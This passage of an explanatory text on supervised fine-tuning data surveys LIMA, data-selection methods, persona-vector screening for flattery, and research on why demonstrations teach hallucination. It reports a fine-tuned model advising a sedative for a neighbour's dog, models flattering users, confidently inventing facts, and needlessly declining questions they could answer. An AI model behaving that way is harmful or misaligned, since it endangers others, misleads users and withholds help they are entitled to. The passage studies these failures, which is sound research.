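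The model was also less reliable on dangerous requests. It responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. When a user asked what to slip into the food of a neighbour's barking dog, it gave advice on a sedative.

### Quality, variety and quantity

To test why the small set worked, Zhou and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on different datasets. They used ChatGPT to grade the helpfulness of the responses from 1 to 6.

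To test quality, LIMA compared a model trained on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange answers with one trained on 2,000 unfiltered answers. The model trained on filtered answers scored about half a point higher. To test variety, LIMA compared the filtered answers with 2,000 wikiHow articles, which were also well written but all answered "how to" questions. The Stack Exchange answers gave significantly better results. To test quantity, LIMA repeatedly doubled the number of filtered answers, up to 16 times as many, and the scores hardly changed.

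None of the three tests fully isolates a single cause. The quality filter also removed answers that were shorter than 1,200 characters or sounded like forum posts, so it selected for length and style as well as accuracy. wikiHow differs from Stack Exchange in much more than variety, as the researchers acknowledge. In the third test, adding more answers of the same kind didn't raise the grades ChatGPT gave, but more examples might still have improved skills that these grades don't measure, or added kinds of conversation that Stack Exchange lacks.

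Another LIMA experiment shows that adding a missing kind of conversation can help a lot. All 1,000 of LIMA's original training examples had a single turn. In 10 live conversations, 45.2% of the model's responses were excellent, and it failed in 15 of 42 turns. The researchers then added 30 multi-turn dialogues, writing 10 themselves and adapting 20 from Stack Exchange comments. A new model trained on all 1,030 examples gave excellent responses 76.1% of the time and failed in 1 of 46 turns. The percentages are rough because there were only ten conversations, but the improvement is large. A developer whose data lack some kind of conversation may gain more from adding a few dozen examples of it than from adding thousands more of the kinds the data already include.

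Meta's experience with Llama 2, including the differences it saw between vendors' data, also suggested that the content of demonstrations matters more than their number. The team found that many outside datasets lacked variety and quality, especially for dialogue. It concluded that tens of thousands of its own demonstrations were enough and stopped at 27,540. *Llama 2* reports no scores for smaller or larger sets, so it doesn't show that this was the best number. Meta also planned further training on preference data, so a developer that relied on SFT alone might need more demonstrations.

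### Does fine-tuning teach only style?

Zhou and colleagues explained their result with the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which proposes that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that fine-tuning only teaches it which style and format to use with users. If this is right, a small set of examples should be enough.

Some later findings support this view. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* reports that a pretrained model can perform strongly as an assistant without fine-tuning if its prompt includes suitable examples. According to *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), the same researchers found that fine-tuning mainly changed the probabilities of stylistic words.

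Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested the hypothesis on tasks with correct answers. They fine-tuned pretrained models on increasing numbers of examples and found that scores followed a power law,

$$P = a D^{1/b}$$

where P is the score in percent, D is the number of examples, and a and b are constants fitted to the results. For Llama 3 8B on school mathematics, a was 19.47 and b was 7.66. The formula gives about 36% for 100 examples, 48% for 1,000 and 62% for 7,500. Ten times as much data always multiplies the score by $10^{1/b}$, so b determines how much a developer gains from collecting more. For the same model, the fitted values give these increases:

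| Task and training data | Relative increase in score from ten times as many examples |
|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K, mostly human-written) | 35% |
| Questions that need two facts (SubQA, adapted from existing questions) | 34% |
| Following detailed instructions (Conifer, mostly synthetic) | 21% |
| Following detailed instructions (Dolly, human-written) | 12% |
| Programming (StarCoder Self-Align, synthetic) | 10% |

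The formula can't hold indefinitely, since no score can exceed 100%. The test checks whether a response obeys constraints such as a word limit. Conifer's prompts contain such constraints, but they are rare in Dolly, a set of about 15,000 examples written by employees of the software company Databricks. Dolly's low figure therefore doesn't show that human-written data are worse.

Raghavendra and colleagues also had GPT-4o classify the models' mistakes on mathematics and two-fact questions. After 100 examples, the models had nearly stopped making formatting mistakes, as the hypothesis predicts. Reasoning mistakes kept falling as the number of examples grew.

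The researchers trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 mathematics examples. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the test problems, and the mathematics copy solved 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their responses, it preferred the LIMA copy's 84.4% of the time and the mathematics copy's only 0.24%, apparently because it rated friendlier, chat-like answers higher even when they were wrong. The original LIMA evaluation also relied on comparing responses, so it could have missed similar weaknesses.

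Knowledge is harder to separate from style. Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events from after Llama 3 8B's pretraining data ended, and wrote a direct question and a two-step question about each. For example, the direct question might ask who had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify, and the two-step question might ask who that singer's father is. After fine-tuning on the direct questions and their answers, the model answered 65% of the direct questions and 37% of the two-step questions correctly. A copy trained on older two-step questions before the same fine-tuning answered 81% and 55% correctly. Fine-tuning therefore changed more than the model's style, because it improved how the model used new facts.

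### How much information does a model need?

These results seem to refute the hypothesis, but Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, argue that the answer depends on how well the model has to perform. They measure what a pretrained model still lacks by the length of the shortest program that makes it reach a given score:

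$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

T is the task, δ is the target score, θ is the pretrained model, and $P_\theta$ is a program that can use the model. Under this version of the hypothesis, short programs are enough to score well on many tasks that would be very complex without the model.

A program may contain training examples, changes to the model's internal numbers, or a prompt. To make the examples as short as possible, the researchers compress them with the model itself, so text to which the model assigns high probability takes little space. A token with probability ½ takes one bit, and one with probability ¼ takes two.

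All three pretrained models in the study solved fewer than 30% of the GSM8K math problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the score of the largest model, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2%. A program of about 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%, and much larger programs hardly improved on that. SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, reached its best GSM8K score only with a program of about 6 gigabytes.

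A few examples can bring a large gain, but the last improvements may need far more data. The program lengths are upper limits, because nobody can prove that a shorter program doesn't exist. Vergara-Browne and colleagues can't calculate how complex a task would be without a pretrained model, so they can't measure exactly how much information the model supplies.

The number of demonstrations a developer needs also depends on later training. In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026), reinforcement learning improved a model's reasoning after fine-tuning on a small set of examples that taught only the structure of a response. The study used one small model and tasks where software can check the answer. When software can't check the answer, as with advice about a difficult conversation, the demonstrations may have to teach more than structure.

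### Scoring examples with a judge model

If a few thousand good examples are enough, a developer with a large collection can look for the best ones. The simplest automatic method is to have another model grade each example. In *AlpaGasus*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) used ChatGPT to rate the accuracy of Alpaca's 52,002 responses, which came from DaVinci003, on a scale from 0 to 5. They kept the 9,229 examples that scored at least 4.5 and fine-tuned LLaMA models on them.

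GPT-4 rated the resulting models above ones trained on all of Alpaca. In a smaller test of the 13-billion-parameter models, three people compared responses to 160 prompts, and the model trained on the filtered data won 63 comparisons, lost 33 and tied 64. Training on the selected examples also gave better results than training on 9,000 random ones. But discarding four fifths of the data slightly lowered the 13-billion-parameter model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, from 47.89 to 46.12.

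The filter also changed the mix of subjects. It removed 82% of all examples but 88% of the programming ones, leaving only 85 programming examples. The researchers attribute the model's lack of improvement in programming to this. A flawed answer to a hard question may still be one of the few examples on its subject, so a project could set a separate threshold for each subject or send such answers back to the trainer for correction.

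Chen and colleagues also applied the same filter to Dolly's 15,000 human-written examples. ChatGPT gave only 2,996 of them a score of at least 4.5, and models trained on these did better than models trained on the whole set. The filter thus removed about 80% of the examples, almost the same share as for Alpaca. Dolly may have contained many poor answers, or ChatGPT may have given low scores to short, plain ones. For example, Dolly's response to "How do I start running?" is a single paragraph that suggests comfortable shoes and a 5K race as a goal, which is useful but less polished than a typical ChatGPT answer.

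A judge's score may also miss what makes an example useful for training. In *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* (Ichinose, Ma and colleagues, 2026), models answered about 250,000 prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, most of them written by real users. One method used a judge model to pick the best of five responses. Another compared the assistant version of a model with its pretrained version and favoured words to which the assistant version gave a higher probability, which was meant to keep what fine-tuning had added and suppress what the two versions shared. On a test based on real conversations, training on the best of five responses raised the average score by 1.3 points over training on a single response. The word-by-word method raised it by 3.6 points, even though the judge graded its responses about the same as ordinary ones.

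### DEITA, worked on five examples

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?*, found that ChatGPT tends to give most examples similar grades when it sees them one at a time. Their method, DEITA, gets finer distinctions by having ChatGPT compare several versions of the same example. It also checks for variety.

1. ChatGPT rewrites a prompt five times, making it more complex each time, and then ranks and scores all six versions together. The researchers did this for 2,000 Alpaca examples.
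2. A small LLaMA model learns to predict these scores, so that it can rate the complexity c of any prompt without further help from ChatGPT.
3. The same two steps with progressively better responses produce a second model, which rates quality q.
4. Each example gets the score s = q × c. For a conversation, the method adds up the scores of its turns.
5. The software sorts the examples from highest to lowest score and goes down the list. It converts each example into a list of numbers that represents its content, and keeps the example only if it isn't too similar to one already chosen. It stops when it has enough.

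In the last step, the published rule keeps an example if its "distance" from the nearest example already chosen is below 0.9. This produces variety only if the number is a similarity, where 1 means identical, so the calculation below treats it as one.

Suppose a developer wants three of these five invented examples:

| Example | Score | Similarity to the nearest chosen example | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
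| The conversation about tomato plants, in three turns | (2 × 4) + (3 × 5) + (1 × 4) = 27 | none chosen yet | keep |
| A week of dinners for someone with a nut allergy | 5 × 5 = 25 | 0.48 | keep |
| A week of dinners for someone with a dairy allergy | 5 × 4 = 20 | 0.96 | skip |
| Finding the mistake in a short program | 4 × 4 = 16 | 0.31 | keep |
| "What is the capital of France?" | 1 × 5 = 5 | not checked | leave out |

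The developer would have chosen both dinner plans and no programming demonstration if score were the only criterion. The tomato conversation ranks first because its score is the sum of three turns, although no single turn scores as high as the dinner plans. The question about France has a perfect answer, but the method doesn't select it. Real users ask questions like this, and selecting only complex prompts gives the model little practice in answering briefly.

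Liu and colleagues tested individual parts of the method by selecting 6,000 examples from two pools. The first had about 300,000 examples from WizardLM, UltraChat and ShareGPT, almost all with responses written by ChatGPT or similar models. The second had 100,000, and mixed human-written examples from Dolly and OpenAssistant with Alpaca and converted academic tasks. After fine-tuning a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on each selection, they used MT-Bench, on which GPT-4 grades responses from 1 to 10:

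| Which examples they chose | First pool | Second pool |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 5.84 | 4.93 |
| Responses the pretrained model found least likely | 4.06 | 1.89 |
| Longest prompts | 5.89 | 4.00 |
| Longest responses | 5.94 | 5.65 |
| Highest complexity by DEITA's score | 6.27 | 5.57 |
| Highest quality by DEITA's score | 6.19 | 5.67 |

The complete method scored 6.46 on MT-Bench with data from the first pool. Selecting data using ChatGPT's direct ratings of 50,000 examples from that pool led to a score of 5.61, lower than random selection. A model trained on LIMA scored 4.29, but it had a sixth as many examples, and the original version of LIMA has no multi-turn dialogues, while MT-Bench conversations have two turns.

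Scores from random selection may vary between draws. Random selection from the second pool scored 4.93 in the main comparison but 4.34 in a separate experiment on variety, a difference of 0.59. The setup may explain part of this. But if another random draw can change the score that much, repeated runs are needed to confirm the apparent gain of 0.64 from the complexity score on that pool.

### Choosing the longest responses

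In the table above, choosing the longest responses from the second pool worked almost as well as using DEITA's quality model, and it required no scoring by ChatGPT. *Long Is More for Alignment* (2024) selects by length alone, keeping the 1,000 longest responses in a dataset.

Training on only the longest responses in Alpaca, a synthetic dataset, produced a model whose responses judges consistently preferred to those of a model trained on LIMA. Judges often favour long responses, but length probably doesn't explain this result. LIMA's training responses were more than twice as long as the longest ones from Alpaca, and the two models' test responses were similar in length. The model trained on the longest Alpaca responses did write more than the one trained on all of Alpaca, so length may have helped it in that comparison.

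A long response usually contains more detail and gives the model more text to learn from. But choosing demonstrations by length would also favor a rambling answer over a short correct one. It works poorly if trainers know that the project rewards length, because they can easily write more without adding anything useful.

### Choosing for a particular task or model

The methods described so far score each example the same way, whatever the developer wants the model to do. LESS (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) starts from a few examples of a target task and selects training data to improve the model's performance on that task.

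It first fine-tunes the model briefly on a small random part of the pool and saves several copies along the way. For each training example, it calculates how training on that example would change each copy's internal numbers. It also calculates which changes would reduce the loss on the target examples. If the two changes point in similar directions, the training example should help. The score for a training example z and a target example z′ is

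$$\text{Inf}(z, z') = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \bar\eta_i \cos\big(\nabla \ell(z'; \theta_i),\ \Gamma(z; \theta_i)\big)$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the i-th saved copy of the model, $\nabla \ell$ is the gradient, which describes how the loss responds to small changes in the model, and Γ is the change that training on z would make to the model, up to its sign and step size. The factor $\bar\eta_i$ is the average step size at that stage. The cosine is 1 for two changes in the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. It ignores the size of the changes. Short responses tend to produce larger gradients, so without the cosine, selection would favor them over long ones.

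LESS selected training data from a pool of academic tasks and human-written examples from Dolly and OpenAssistant. Training on the top-ranked 5% often gave better results on the target task than training on the whole pool. But a general assistant has no single target task. A developer could use a sample of real conversations as the target, but the selected data would then have the same gaps as the sample.

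*Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025) proposes a faster way to use target examples. The method fine-tunes a model on the target examples, then selects the training examples on which the model's predictions changed most. With about 8,000 selected examples, this reduced test loss more than random selection did. The gain over random selection was small when the target and training examples came from the same source, as expected, since a random sample would then already resemble the target.

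Another approach is to choose data that fits the model. GRAPE, which Zhang, Dai and Peng introduced in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit* (2025), gathers responses to each prompt from different models and keeps the one with the highest average log probability per token under the pretrained model to be fine-tuned. Training therefore doesn't push the model towards wording or reasoning very different from its own. The study used synthetic responses, but the method could also choose among alternative replies in OpenAssistant's trees.

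A response can fit a model well and still be wrong. If a model tends to name Sydney as the capital of Australia, GRAPE may select a response that repeats the mistake over one that corrects it. GRAPE works best when a separate check has already confirmed that all the candidate responses are correct.

### Does selection beat random choice?

A simple alternative to selection methods is choosing examples at random, which takes very little computation and preserves the pool's mix of subjects, apart from chance variation. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested methods in which a model scores examples without help from a stronger one. Almost none of them clearly beat random choice on two pools of about a million examples each, both with mostly model-written responses. The researchers concluded that variety mattered more than high quality scores. Choosing longer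 examples helped fairly reliably, especially with the weaker of the two pretrained models they used.

*Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (Ivison, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested methods for selecting up to 2.5 million examples from pools of up to 5.8 million human-written and synthetic examples. Many published methods did worse than random choice, and some got worse as the pool grew. One simple method did consistently well. It uses a pretrained model's internal representation of each text to find training examples that resemble examples of the target tasks.

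Smaller studies favour selection more. *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (2026) compares nine methods, one of them random, for choosing 10,000 examples from each of three pools. Its own method beat the best competitor by about 2 to 3% on one model and 1 to 2% on the other. *Importance-Aware Data Selection for Efficient LLM Instruction Tuning* (2025) reports that random selections of 1 to 15% of Alpaca always did worse than the full set, while selections made with its own method did better. Both papers introduce a new method, and their researchers had more reason to tune that method carefully than to tune its competitors.

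The size of the pool explains some of the disagreement. Suppose a scoring model mistakenly gives top marks to one example in 500. A pool of 50,000 then contains 100 mistakes, which can make up at most 1% of a selection of 10,000. A pool of 5 million contains 10,000, enough to fill the whole selection. A very large budget also leaves less room to improve on random selection, because 2.5 million examples picked at random from 5.8 million will include about 43% of any better selection.

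The benefit of selection also depends on how noisy the pool is. In the study of answer divergence, the new method beat training on everything by 4.89 points for one model when the pool was noisy, a larger advantage than on cleaner data. Demonstrations that reviewers have already checked are closer to a clean pool, so selecting among them will probably help less.

Selection also takes computing power. Calculating a gradient takes about as much computation as a training step on the same text, so LESS with four saved copies of the model may need more computation to select 5% of a pool than to train once on the whole pool. Selection is still worthwhile if the developer trains many models on the selected examples, or if the discarded examples would have made the model worse. Chen and colleagues report that filtering Alpaca cut the cost of training their 13-billion-parameter model from $225.28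 to $40.96, but that saving doesn't account for the cost of the 52,002 ChatGPT ratings used for filtering.

Paying people to write demonstrations usually costs more than training on them. If a project pays trainers for 10,000 demonstrations and trains on the best 2,000, it pays for five demonstrations for every one it uses. Discarding the other 8,000 saves some computing time but none of the trainers' pay. A smaller set lowers the writing cost only if the developer knows what to ask for before the trainers start.

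Which selection method does better can depend on the test. In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026), selections of 10% of a synthetic dataset beat the full dataset in nearly every evaluation. One method, IFD, favours responses that the prompt barely helps the model predict. It beat DEITA on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a model judges the responses, but DEITA did better on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning problems with known answers. A developer who selects examples with one language model and tests the result with a similar one may mainly be measuring how well the selection matches what those models rate highly.

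### Which properties predict gains?

In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape LLM Alignment Quality*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) compared more than 1,000 fine-tuned models. They trained many pretrained models on datasets for general conversation, mathematics and programming, and measured the changes on a range of tests. The best predictor of improvement was the dataset's perplexity under the pretrained model. Models tended to improve more when trained on low-perplexity data, meaning text to which they already assigned relatively high probability. Perplexity often predicted gains better than the similarity between the training data and the test did.

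Liu and colleagues had seen the same pattern. Their worst results by far came from the examples with the highest perplexity, many of which had very short responses. GRAPE's selection of probable responses is consistent with both findings. However, Harada and colleagues compared whole datasets, so their result doesn't show that a developer should delete every unusual example. A trainer's correction of a common mistake would have high perplexity for a model that makes the mistake, and may be among the most valuable examples in the set.

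Some combinations of training data and test worked well for every model in the study, while others helped only some. A developer who has tuned a selection for one pretrained model may therefore need to check it again when moving to a newer one.

### Screening for unwanted traits

Accurate, varied and well-written examples can still give a model an unwanted character, for example if they agree with the user too readily. *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to look for such examples before training. The method uses activations, the numbers a model calculates internally as it processes text.

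For flattery, the researchers give a model two opposing sets of instructions, one to flatter the user and one to be candid. They average the activations over the responses of each kind and subtract one average from the other. The result, called a persona vector, is the direction in which the activations move when the model flatters. To screen a dataset D, they compare each training response $y_i$ with the response $y'_i$ that the model would have given to the same prompt $x_i$:

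$$\Delta P = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_i \big[a(x_i, y_i) - a(x_i, y'_i)\big] \cdot \hat v$$

The function a gives the average activations over a response, and $\hat v$ is the persona vector scaled to length 1. Suppose a training response has a projection of 3.0 onto the flattery vector and the model's own response has 1.2. The difference of 1.8 suggests that training on this example would make the model flatter users more. A flattering example would change the model little if its own response were just as flattering.

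The researchers tested the method on real chat data with model-written responses. Models trained on examples with large differences showed more of the unwanted trait than models trained on random examples, even after another model had removed the examples that openly displayed the trait. For instance, requests for romantic role-play scored high for flattery, a connection that a reviewer reading one conversation at a time could easily miss.

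The method requires the model to generate a new response to every prompt, which takes a lot of computation for a large dataset, and it finds only traits that the developer has thought to define. An example with a high score may still be worth keeping. Comforting someone after a bereavement may call for some of the same warmth as flattery, and deleting every such demonstration could leave the assistant cold. A project that screens trainers' work this way would still need someone to read the flagged conversations before removing them.

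## Why can accurate demonstrations teach a model to make things up?

When OpenAI announced ChatGPT in 2022, it warned that the model sometimes wrote plausible but wrong answers, which researchers call hallucinations. OpenAI named SFT as one cause, explaining that the ideal answer depends on what the model knows, not on what the person writing the demonstration knows.

Careful trainers can make the problem worse. In the earlier example about tomato plants, the trainer looked up how quickly the pots dry out before writing a response. If the pretrained model had never learned this, SFT would train it to confidently state something it doesn't know. A reviewer checking for trainers' factual mistakes wouldn't catch the problem, because the claim is true.

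### Information the model cannot see

Researchers had worked out the general argument by 2021. A trainer writes a response x using some information h, such as a fact from a website, which the model doesn't have. The model can only learn how often trainers give each response to a prompt, averaged over everything they might have known:

$$P(x) = \sum_h P(h)\, P(x \mid h)$$

All these probabilities are for a given prompt. One way to draw a response from P(x) is to draw a value of h from P(h) and then write what a trainer would write after observing that value. A model that imitates trainers perfectly therefore behaves as if it had guessed the missing information and then treated the guess as fact.

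Suppose a user asks which weekday a small library closes early. The trainer checks the library's website and writes "Thursday". If the model has no information about the answer, each of the five weekdays has a probability of 20%. Trainers confidently name a day whatever the website says, so P(x | h) is zero for "I'm not sure" under every h, and so is the sum over h. The model therefore names a day anyway, and is wrong four times out of five.

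The argument also applies when the model lacks a trainer's common sense or skill, not just their factual knowledge. A trainer with a lot of common sense rarely needs to ask a user for clarification, so a model with less common sense learns to ask just as rarely. A trainer who is good at mental arithmetic seldom uses a calculator, so a model that is bad at arithmetic learns not to use one either. The developer gets no warning, because the model's guesses read just like informed responses.

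The opposite error occurs when pretraining has taught the model things the trainer doesn't know. If a trainer who never studied chemistry answers chemistry questions with "I don't know", a model that picked up the answers from textbooks learns to withhold them. It may also learn to ask for information it doesn't need. This is less dangerous than inventing facts, but it wastes some of the model's knowledge and can lead the developer to underestimate the model.

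An invented example shows both errors. A model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly.

| What the model learned to do | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything, because the trainers answered everything | 64 | 36 | 0 |
| Answer only what it knows | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| Decline 20 chemistry questions it could answer, because the trainers declined them, and answer the rest | 44 | 36 | 20 |
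| Decline 40 questions regardless of what it knows | 38.4 | 21.6 | 40 |

In the first row, the model makes 36 confident errors, although every demonstration was correct. The last row shows that adding "I don't know" to the training data isn't enough, because the model has to learn to say it when it doesn't know the answer.

This argument describes what SFT rewards. Fine-tuned models may behave differently, because they imitate trainers imperfectly and later training can change their behaviour. Several experiments have tested how much unfamiliar facts matter in practice.

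### Fine-tuning on facts new to the model

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) controlled how many of the training facts were new to the model. They used Google's pretrained model PaLM 2-S and short factual questions such as "Where is Paris located?"

To find out what the model already knew, the researchers asked it each question with ten different sets of example questions. For each set, they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 answers drawn with some randomness. They classified a fact as unknown if none of these answers was correct, which was the case for about 36% of the facts. They divided the rest by how reliably the model recalled them.

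The researchers then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Its accuracy on new questions usually peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. At that point, removing the unknown facts from the training data made almost no difference to accuracy. After 50 passes, the model had learned everything in the dataset, and the unknown facts had clearly lowered its accuracy on new questions.

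The contrast was sharpest when the training data contained only one kind of fact:

| Facts in the training data | Accuracy at the best stopping point | Accuracy after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Always recalled in the model's most probable answers | 40.5% | 40.0% |
| Sometimes recalled in them | 43.6% | 43.2% |
| Recalled only in some of the random answers | 39.2% | 35.4% |
| Never recalled | 37.5% | 25.8% |

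After 50 passes on unknown facts, the model also gave wrong answers about things it had known well. Its accuracy on the best-known facts in the test was 55.8%, down from 95.6% at the best stopping point. Training on facts that the model sometimes recalled gave better results than training only on the best-known facts, mainly because it helped the model answer other questions about facts it sometimes recalled.

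Gekhman and colleagues summarised the effect with a formula fitted to all their training runs:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

The two N terms are the numbers of known and unknown training facts the model has learned so far, and |D| is the size of the dataset. Learning a number of unknown facts equal to a tenth of the dataset's size lowers accuracy by about 0.8 points, and learning the same number of known facts raises it by roughly as much. The pattern was the same but less than half as strong on types of questions absent from the training data.

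Stopping training early seems to avoid most of the harm, but chat assistant developers may have reasons to continue, and Ouyang and colleagues trained for 16 passes. Gekhman and colleagues tested one model on answers of a few words and counted every wrong answer as a hallucination. Their experiment does not show how much damage unfamiliar facts do in a mixed set of essays, advice and programming help.

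### What a model falls back on

In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) studied the form that errors take. They hypothesize that when a model can't work out the answer to an unfamiliar training question, it can still lower its loss by learning which answers such questions usually have. It would then give the same kind of answer to unfamiliar questions from users.

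They tested this on Llama 2 7B with multiple-choice questions from MMLU. In one version of the training data, the correct answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the other, this was true only of familiar questions, and the answers to unfamiliar ones were split equally between B and C. The models trained on each version both favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread over all four letters, and the second's approached an even split between B and C.

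A second experiment used TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short answers, and three versions of the training data:

- With correct answers to every question, the model gave more and more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar.
- With "I don't know" as the response to unfamiliar questions, it increasingly said that instead.
- With the same number of "I don't know" responses placed without regard to familiarity, it declined familiar and unfamiliar questions about equally often.

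The third result matches the last row of the invented example above. It also suggests a risk for projects that write guidelines about admitting uncertainty. If a trainer writes "I'm not sure" where a person would be unsure, the phrase may appear almost at random relative to the facts the model has learned.

### Human responses against the model's own

Both experiments used short answers. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) studied longer ones, including responses written by people, and measured accuracy with FActScore, a program that splits a text into individual facts and calculates what percentage are correct.

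In a pilot study, the pretrained Llama 2 7B wrote biographies of well-known people and scored 39.1 for accuracy, or 55.4 when its prompt included relevant documents. The researchers then fine-tuned one copy of the model on biographies written with the documents and another on biographies written without them. The copy trained on the more accurate biographies was slightly less accurate, scoring 35.7 compared with 37.9.

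That gap is small for a test on 183 people. It grew much larger with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. When the researchers used the document-based biographies as the better responses and the model's own as the worse ones, the score fell to 23.5. Lin and colleagues suggest that the document-based biographies contained facts the model didn't know, and that the training pushed it to produce similar details without the documents.

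The main experiment used Llama 2 70B and 3,200 prompts from OpenAssistant, each with the best human response. For comparison, the researchers had the pretrained model write its own responses after seeing five human-written examples. A third training set used the model's responses for prompts that needed facts and human responses for the others. An AI judge compared each model's general helpfulness with that of the model trained on human responses.

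| Training responses | FActScore on biographies | Correct facts per biography | Wrong facts per biography | Wins against the human-response model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained model with examples in the prompt) | 53.1 | 15.3 | 13.5 | not tested |
| Human | 44.7 | 21.1 | 26.8 | 50% by definition |
| Model's own | 48.5 | 19.6 | 20.6 | 48.1% |
| Model's own for factual prompts, human for others | 49.5 | 19.9 | 19.5 | 51.2% |

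Training on human responses doubled the number of wrong facts but also added almost six correct ones per biography. The score therefore fell partly because the model wrote more. Training had taught it to give detailed responses, and some of the extra details required facts it had not learned.

The results were less consistent on other questions. Using the model's own responses raised the score from 38.6 to 42.0 on factual prompts from a general test, but lowered it from 54.4 to 53.3 on a third set. OpenAssistant's volunteers also made factual mistakes, so unfamiliar facts may not explain the whole difference. The pilot study is stronger evidence on this point because its more accurate training responses produced the less accurate model.

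### A habit of guessing or a loss of knowledge?

These findings have two possible explanations. The model may learn to answer confidently whether or not it has the answer, as the argument about hidden information predicts. Or new facts may disrupt those it has already stored, so that it can no longer answer questions it used to get right.

Later work supports the forgetting explanation more strongly than the earlier studies did. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) reproduces the result of Gekhman and colleagues and attributes it to interference between new facts and similar old ones. If so, protecting old knowledge should prevent most of the errors. Self-distillation, which keeps the model's predictions close to those it made before fine-tuning, cut the loss of known facts from about 15 percentage points to 2. Freezing some of the model's parameters had a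 similar effect, and suits developers who don't need the model to learn new facts. Both methods also helped in ordinary fine-tuning on Alpaca.

Forgetting can't explain every error. In the experiment with B and C, the model's answers to unfamiliar questions followed the training data, and it had never known the answers to those questions. Forgetting may explain errors about facts the model used to know, while the other explanation applies to facts it never knew.

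Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found that the distribution of new facts across types matters as well as their number. They invented people with a birth year, a death year, a university and a subject of study, taught some of these facts to a small Qwen model by further pretraining, and then fine-tuned it for three passes. When every training fact of one type was new, such as all the subjects of study, accuracy on known facts of that type fell by more than half. Accuracy on the other types and on real-world questions also fell.

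A few new facts did little harm if the model also saw known facts of the same type, but without those known facts, even a small number of new ones caused severe errors. This result suggests that adding a batch of demonstrations about an entirely new subject is riskier than scattering new facts among familiar ones.

Dang and colleagues also examined attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier words when predicting the next one. After training on new facts, the model gave less weight to the person's name in the question and more to the surrounding words. Errors spread most readily to questions with similar wording. Adding a few known facts near the end of training restored much of the attention to names and reduced the errors. The researchers repeated their key experiments on models with up to 32 billion parameters.

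### Errors that begin before fine-tuning

Demonstrations are only one source of hallucinations. In Lin and colleagues' main experiment, the pretrained model got nearly half the facts wrong in the biographies it wrote before being fine-tuned on any conversations.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that pretraining would produce such errors even if every training document were true. In their proof, a model that produced only valid statements could also be used to tell valid statements from invalid ones, so generating valid statements must be at least as hard as judging whether statements are valid. Under certain conditions, the error rate in generated text is at least about twice the error rate in judging.

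Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern. A model that hasn't learned a person's birthday can't work it out from other information, so it can't reliably tell whether a given date is right. The share of such facts that appear only once in the training data estimates how much the data leave out. If 20% of the birthdays appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. This result applies to models whose probabilities match the training data well, as pretraining encourages. A model can fall below this error rate by saying "I don't know" more often than the phrase appears in its training text.

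Kalai and colleagues say hallucinations survive later training largely because of how developers grade models. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". In the invented example, the model that answers everything makes 36 errors but scores 64 on such a test, while the one that answers "I don't know" instead of guessing scores 60. A developer choosing by score would pick the model that guesses.

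Their proposal is to state a confidence target t in the test's instructions. A correct answer still earns one point and "I don't know" earns none, but a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With a target of 0.5, a mistake costs one point, and the two models score 28 and 60. With a target of 0.75, a mistake costs three points (the paper prints two, but its own formula gives three).

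This account is compatible with the argument about demonstrations. Pretraining leaves gaps in what a model knows, demonstrations influence how it responds when a question falls in one of those gaps, and grading affects which version of the model a developer keeps. But Kalai and colleagues don't measure how much each stage contributes, so their paper doesn't show how much improving the demonstrations would help.

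### Putting the trainer's information in the prompt

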